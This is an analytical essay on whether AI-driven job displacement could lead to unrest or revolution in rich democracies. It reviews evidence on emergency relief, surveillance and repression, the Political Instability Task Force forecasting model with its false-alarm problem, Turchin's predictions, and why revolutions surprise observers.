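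Administration was a bigger obstacle than money. Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits because many states' computers could not work out a percentage of each person's former pay. Some people waited months for their first payment, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion. Without such emergency measures, unemployment insurance is poorly suited to displaced professionals. Florida, for example, has paid at most $275 a week, about 14% of a $100,000 salary, and for only 12 weeks when unemployment is low.

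The US government also provided little help after the surge in Chinese imports. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) estimated that, for every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, households lost about $550 a year in wages per adult and gained about $58 per person in government payments. Most of that $58 came from disability, medical and retirement programmes, and less than a dollar came from the programme Congress had designed for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

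The government could afford to do much more in 2020 than it did for those towns, so the difference was largely political. The pandemic was easy to see, the unemployed clearly hadn't caused it, and it hit every congressional district in the same month. A sudden AI shock might share these features, and speed would then make relief more likely. Gradual losses scattered across professions could continue for years without an emergency that forced Congress to act.

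However, emergency help tends to end with the emergency. In 2021 Congress increased payments to families with children, and child poverty fell to 5.2%. The increase expired at the end of the year, and the rate was 12.4% a year later. India's work guarantee avoided this problem because people could claim it whenever the rains failed, without waiting for a new law. A benefit that rose automatically with long-term unemployment would likewise help workers displaced by AI without a new law, although a legislature could still repeal it.

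Hendrycks and colleagues propose a tax on AI services to fund rebates to the public. Because a government could later stop paying, which is the commitment problem again, they also suggest giving every citizen a digital key to a share of the country's computing power. Only the owner could activate that share or rent it out, so people would have something to withhold once employers no longer needed their work. The keys would protect people only as long as those who controlled the data centres respected them, and a government willing to cancel payments might also cancel the keys.

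### Surveillance as an alternative to relief

Governments can also respond to unrest with force, and AI makes it easier to identify the people involved. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, tests whether this works by studying facial recognition in China. It combines 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition software and cameras in the quarter after unrest broke out.

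Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases prevented protests, since unrest usually dies down anyway and a before-and-after comparison would not isolate their effect. More people protest on fine days, but good weather led to fewer protests in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Unrest also helped fund better tools of control, because the companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers.

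The reports of unrest came from news coverage, so part of the apparent effect could be tighter censorship in the places that bought cameras. Surveillance has also failed to prevent major protests in China. In November 2022, crowds in several cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions, some holding blank sheets of paper. Police traced many of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks.

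In later work, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They did not find this pattern for AI bought from the United States. These findings show which kinds of countries are buying the technology, but not whether it works as well for governments with fewer trained officials and poorer records of who their citizens are.

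Surveillance may also make governments less willing to provide relief. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties and found that local governments with better digital surveillance arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Officials who could identify the few people likely to organise a protest had less need to keep everyone else content. This is some of the only direct evidence for the concern, raised by both the bargaining models and *Gradual Disempowerment*, that rulers will stop making concessions once they can control people easily.

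### When repression provokes revolt

Force can also turn a small protest into a large one. In Kyiv on 30 November 2013, riot police beat a few hundred demonstrators, many of them students, who were protesting against President Yanukovych's decision not to sign an agreement with the European Union. The next day hundreds of thousands of people filled the city centre. The movement that followed brought Yanukovych down within three months.

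Studies of civil wars have found that bombardment can either reduce or increase insurgent activity. Russian forces in Chechnya shelled villages more or less at random, and Jason Lyall (2009) found that insurgent attacks then fell by about a quarter compared with similar villages that were not shelled. In the Vietnam War, an American system for scoring villages rounded the scores, so nearly identical villages could receive very different amounts of bombing. Comparing such villages, Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín (2018) found that bombing increased both insurgent activity and support for the insurgents.

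Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov (2019) offer a partial explanation from Ukraine, where Stalin's policies starved more than 3 million people in the early 1930s. For decades afterwards, the areas that suffered most were unusually loyal to Moscow when it could punish them and unusually hostile when it could not. Repression can therefore suppress opposition while increasing the underlying hatred. A government that relied on it could look secure until it lost a war or ran out of money.

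AI might reduce the backlash by making repression more precise. If the police arrest only organisers, people who have done nothing have less reason to join the rebels, and fewer outsiders see a quiet arrest than a beating in a public square. Measures that affect everyone are still risky. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) found that when China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users installed software to get around the block, then used it to read about politics on other forbidden sites. Nepal's ban on social media in 2025 had much worse consequences for its government.

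Patricia Justino compared government transfers with policing across Indian states. She found that transfers reduced riots over several years, while policing helped only in the short term and might cause more discontent later. Her data come from before police had facial recognition, so AI could change the comparison. But a government under pressure may not wait for the better long-term option. The Chinese local governments in *AI-tocracy* bought cameras within three months of a protest, whereas building an agency that can find, pay and retrain millions of displaced workers takes years.

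## How well revolutions can be forecast

Forecasts of which countries are in danger would help because a government that needs years to build a relief agency has to start before unrest begins. Researchers are fairly good at identifying fragile countries but much worse at predicting when one will break down. Their best-known forecasting model also leaves out unemployment.

### The Task Force model

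*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a model designed to predict instability two years ahead. The model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of American academics. The team included Goldstone and Ted Robert Gurr, leading advocates of two rival theories.

"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" counts civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority in countries with more than 500,000 people. It finds 141 such episodes in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, a rate of 1.9%. It excludes peaceful transitions to democracy, and so leaves out several of the revolutions that ended communism in Eastern Europe.

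For 117 of the episodes, they had reliable data from two years earlier. They compared the country in each of these episodes with three stable countries from the same region and year, and looked for the factors that best separated the two groups.

The model used only four predictors to forecast political instability. The most important was the type of government. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where voters choose the leader but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Other things being equal, the odds of instability in such a country were about 37 times those in a full dictatorship and 14 times those in a full democracy. The other predictors were high infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The model correctly classified about 80% of the countries that became unstable and 82%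 of those that did not.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that ratings of factionalism partly reflect violence that has already begun, which would make the forecast circular. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of government type hardly changed.

Economic growth did not improve the forecasts, whether measured over one year or five, and neither did inflation, the Gini coefficient, the share of young adults or the share of people with higher education. This counts against theories that expect an economic shock to bring down governments by itself, but less strongly than it seems. The main forecasts use conditions two years before the instability, so they would miss a slump that began the year before a revolution. They also already use infant mortality, which reflects how rich a country is and so leaves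 less for other economic measures to explain. The published selection of rejected variables does not include unemployment.

### Why most alarms are false

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on nearly all countries from 1995 to 2004. They estimated each year's risks from earlier data and flagged the riskiest fifth of countries.

| | Instability two years later | No instability | Total |
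|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 outbreaks (86%) and correctly classified 81% of the stable cases. But only 18 of its 251 alarms (7%) were correct. Stable cases outnumbered outbreaks by 58 to 1, so misclassifying 19% of them produced 233 false alarms. Predicting stability in every case would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed every outbreak.

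An outbreak was still about 24 times as likely after an alarm as without one. An alarm could therefore justify a cheap precaution such as sending more diplomats, but not evacuating a country.

In one of the original tests, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth went on to have an outbreak. That share was high partly because the researchers had built the sample so that a quarter of the cases were about to become unstable. In the worldwide test, the riskiest tenth had 14 outbreaks in about 125 country-years, or 11%.

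The worldwide test was also easier than real forecasting, because the researchers had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model performed best in 1995 to 2004, the years the test covered, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab Spring contributed to the decline because it struck dictatorships, but it does not fully explain it. Models of peaceful uprisings and of armed conflict had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

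Newer systems use more data and update more often. The ViEWS project publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh forecast conflict from the topics that newspapers cover. They call forecasting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem", because past violence is usually the best guide to future violence. Most of the countries where AI could displace many professionals have had no recent violence. Because these systems forecast armed conflict, they could also miss a peaceful revolution.

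### How often governments fall

The Task Force's list of episodes makes it possible to estimate a rate for rich democracies. Eighteen countries, including the United States, Japan, France and Sweden, were democracies throughout the period and rich for most of it. They had two episodes in nearly 900 country-years. In 1958 an army revolt in Algeria brought down France's Fourth Republic, and from 1971 the conflict in Northern Ireland counted as an ethnic war in the United Kingdom. (Israel, if one includes it, adds a third, from 1987.)

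| Countries and period | Events counted | Rate per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 rich democracies, 1955–2003 | Successful revolutions | 0 |
| 18 rich democracies, 1955–2003 | Task Force episodes | 0.2 |
| All other countries, 1955–2003 | Task Force episodes | 2.1 |
| 24 European countries, 1919–2008 | Coups and revolutions, including failed attempts | 5.5 |

There are so few country-years that, despite the zero, the true rate of revolution in rich democracies could be as high as about 0.3% a year.

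The European figure comes from Ponticelli and Voth, who found an average of 0.055 revolutions per country per year, or roughly 70 in total. Five of them were in Germany in 1923, including Hitler's Beer Hall Putsch and communist risings in Saxony and Thuringia, and all five failed. Because the figure includes failed attempts, the yearly chance that a European government would fall to a revolution was far lower than 5.5%. The figure also averages very different periods. Unrest of all kinds fell from 1.8 incidents per country per year between the world wars to 0.7 in 1994–2008.

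False alarms would be an even bigger problem in rich democracies. If the Task Force model were as accurate there as in the worldwide test, it would produce about 20 correct alarms and 1,900 false ones per 10,000 country-years, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Peter Turchin predicted that the next decade would probably be "a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. He based this on his political stress index, which was rising even though unrest in those countries had been falling.

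Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, judged the 2010 prediction accurate. They counted riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018, using a database built largely from newspaper reports. After 2010, both increased roughly tenfold in the United States and Britain, and they also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

A continued decline in unrest would have proved the forecast wrong. But the forecast gave no threshold for growing instability, and Turchin and Korotayev chose their measure when the decade was nearly over. Most of the increase was in peaceful protest. Riots had been more common than demonstrations in the United States in the 1960s, but after 2010 demonstrations were five times as common as riots. Turchin's theory is meant to explain revolutions and civil wars, but he and Korotayev left revolutions and major government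 crises out of the assessment because they are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend.

The simultaneous rise in five countries also suggests a common cause, which need not be a surplus of elites. The 2008 financial crisis is an obvious candidate. Funke and colleagues found that demonstrations usually increase after financial crises, so someone who knew only that history could have predicted more unrest in early 2010. But a tenfold rise is much larger than usual, and smartphones may have made protests easier to organise and report.

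The forecast looks better in light of the events of 2020 and early 2021, when Americans held enormous protests over the murder of George Floyd and a crowd stormed the Capitol. Turchin and Korotayev had finished their analysis in January 2020 and later added a postscript on the pandemic and the Floyd protests. They compare social pressures to the strain that builds up before an earthquake, and accept that the trigger may be impossible to predict. On that view, Turchin deserves some credit for identifying a dangerous period, but he predicted little about what would happen in it.

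Independent tests of the theory are rare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field Turchin founded, identifies 35 works that focus on the theory. Only two were designed to test it, and one of those is Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment.

Turchin has since made a stronger claim. *Work on Political Instability* lists a November 2025 interview whose German headline translates as "The USA is in the middle of a revolution". A year later, Americans voted on schedule and the opposition won both houses of Congress. No mass movement had overthrown the government, so the claim could be true only under a looser definition of revolution, which would make it much less alarming.

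A forecast about AI could avoid this ambiguity by giving, for example, a 30% chance that a named database will record at least 20 American riots over job losses in 2030. Published predictions of unrest from AI are vaguer. Turchin expects displaced lawyers to join radical groups within about a decade, but does not say how many would have to join for the prediction to come true. Heath's account of a civil war relies on the doubtful figure of 75%.

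### Fiscal strain instead of crisis

In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), Zeng, Blank and Schroeder make a less dramatic prediction than Turchin. They expect governments to have growing difficulty paying for pensions and health care as the working-age share of the population shrinks. By "instability" they mean political tension or a major change of political direction, which can develop gradually, whereas Turchin's crises involve a breakdown of the state. Both predictions could therefore come true.

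They compared the United States, Sweden, India and China. The working-age share of China's population peaked in 2010 and should fall by about 15 percentage points by 2050, so they predict a fiscal crisis there. They expect Sweden to remain stable, India to need more tax revenue, and the United States to cope if its politicians can agree on how to pay for Social Security, the public pension system. They also doubt that surplus graduates are dangerous, because people with high status and low pay have long existed without causing instability.

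The evidence for the Chinese crisis is weaker than it seems. Zeng and colleagues projected the ratio of revenue to spending by extending the last three years of data in a straight line, which gives almost no change in any of the four countries. Their prediction of a crisis is based on their reasoning about ageing instead. They also asked the chatbot Claude for a forecast and reported that its answer overlapped with theirs, but Claude's figures don't point to a crisis. It predicted that Chinese revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP and spending from 35% to 31%, which would shrink the deficit slightly, from 9% to 8% of GDP.

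Zeng and colleagues assume no large shocks, so their projections do not cover rapid displacement by AI. They mention that automation could eliminate middle-class jobs and lead to a dramatic political shift. AI could also ease the problem they describe. If China's working-age share falls from about 73% to 58% over 40 years, output per worker would have to grow by only about 0.6% a year to keep output per person from falling. The government would still have to tax that output, and much of it might go to profits instead of wages.

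### Why revolutions come as a surprise

The people with the most at stake have often failed to see a revolution coming. In a speech in Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". In September 1977, the CIA judged the shah of Iran to be very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the shah would fall. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

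Kuran, who collected these examples, argues that such surprises will continue because people hide their opposition to a government that looks strong. This also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal their old grievances and exaggerate how early they turned against the government, which gives historians plenty of evidence for almost any explanation. This is a problem for theories of revolution based on famous cases, because nobody collects the grievances that people hid in countries where the government survived.

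Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the Iranian Revolution. People in a revolution act mostly on guesses about what others will do, and those guesses can change suddenly and unpredictably. In Kuran's model, a perfect secret survey could reveal how close a country is to revolt. If Kurzman is right, even that survey might not reveal this, because many people would not yet know what they were going to do.

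Any probability of revolution due to AI therefore describes a group of similar-looking countries. A 2% risk means that about one in fifty of them would have a revolution, and the forecaster may be unable to tell which. In Granovetter's model, a slightly wider spread of people's thresholds for joining can turn a riot of a few people into one that nearly everybody joins. No survey of displaced programmers could measure their willingness to protest that precisely. For the same reason, a lack of protest is weak evidence that a country is safe. Most visible anger never leads to a revolution, so it is weak evidence of danger too.

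Kuran's argument applies less to open democracies. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* says that unforeseen uprisings can occur wherever repression keeps people from stating their political views. A mass movement over AI would probably give more warning in Canada than in China, although its size and timing could still be a surprise.

### Forecasting without a precedent

All of these forecasts assume that the future will resemble the past in some important way. The Task Force model would give Canada the same risk at 25% unemployment as at 5% if the model's four predictors stayed the same. Adding unemployment would help only a little, because in past recessions unemployment mostly rose while output and tax revenue fell. The data therefore contain little information about what happens when machines replace workers and output keeps growing. The effects of the existing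 predictors could also change. For example, AI might make dictatorships more stable by improving surveillance, or less stable by reducing the number of people they reward for loyalty. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model became less accurate within a few years even without an economic transformation.

AI could still affect the model's forecast by changing politics. If a dispute over who should benefit from AI turned a full democracy into a partial one with factionalism, the 14-fold difference in odds would raise a yearly risk of 0.2% to about 3%. This estimate is rough because most of the factional democracies in the data were much poorer than the United States or France. Such a change is conceivable, since Polity, the data set behind the model's categories of government, briefly moved the United States below its threshold for democracy at the end of 2020.

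A simple way to estimate the risk from AI is to start with the historical rate and estimate how many times higher displacement would make it. The table does this for a rich democracy, assuming a 20% chance that fast displacement happens at the start of the decade. Both the 20% and the multipliers are invented.

| Effect of fast displacement on yearly risk | Ten-year risk if it happens | Overall ten-year risk |
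|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2% | 2% |
| 5 times higher | 11% | 4% |
| 20 times higher | 37% | 9% |

These are the risks of any Task Force episode, including coups and ethnic wars, so the risk of a revolution alone would be lower. The result depends heavily on the multiplier, which nobody can estimate from past data. The studies of income and civil war found effects much smaller than a fivefold increase, but they covered ordinary price changes in poorer countries.

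Forecasters could learn more from smaller events such as strikes and protests over AI, which are common enough to test a forecast within a year or two. They could publish predictions for each region from two models, only one of which includes local exposure to AI. If the model with AI exposure did no better even after large job losses, that would be a reason to doubt high multipliers. If it did much better, forecasters would still have to work out how often such protests turn into anything worse.
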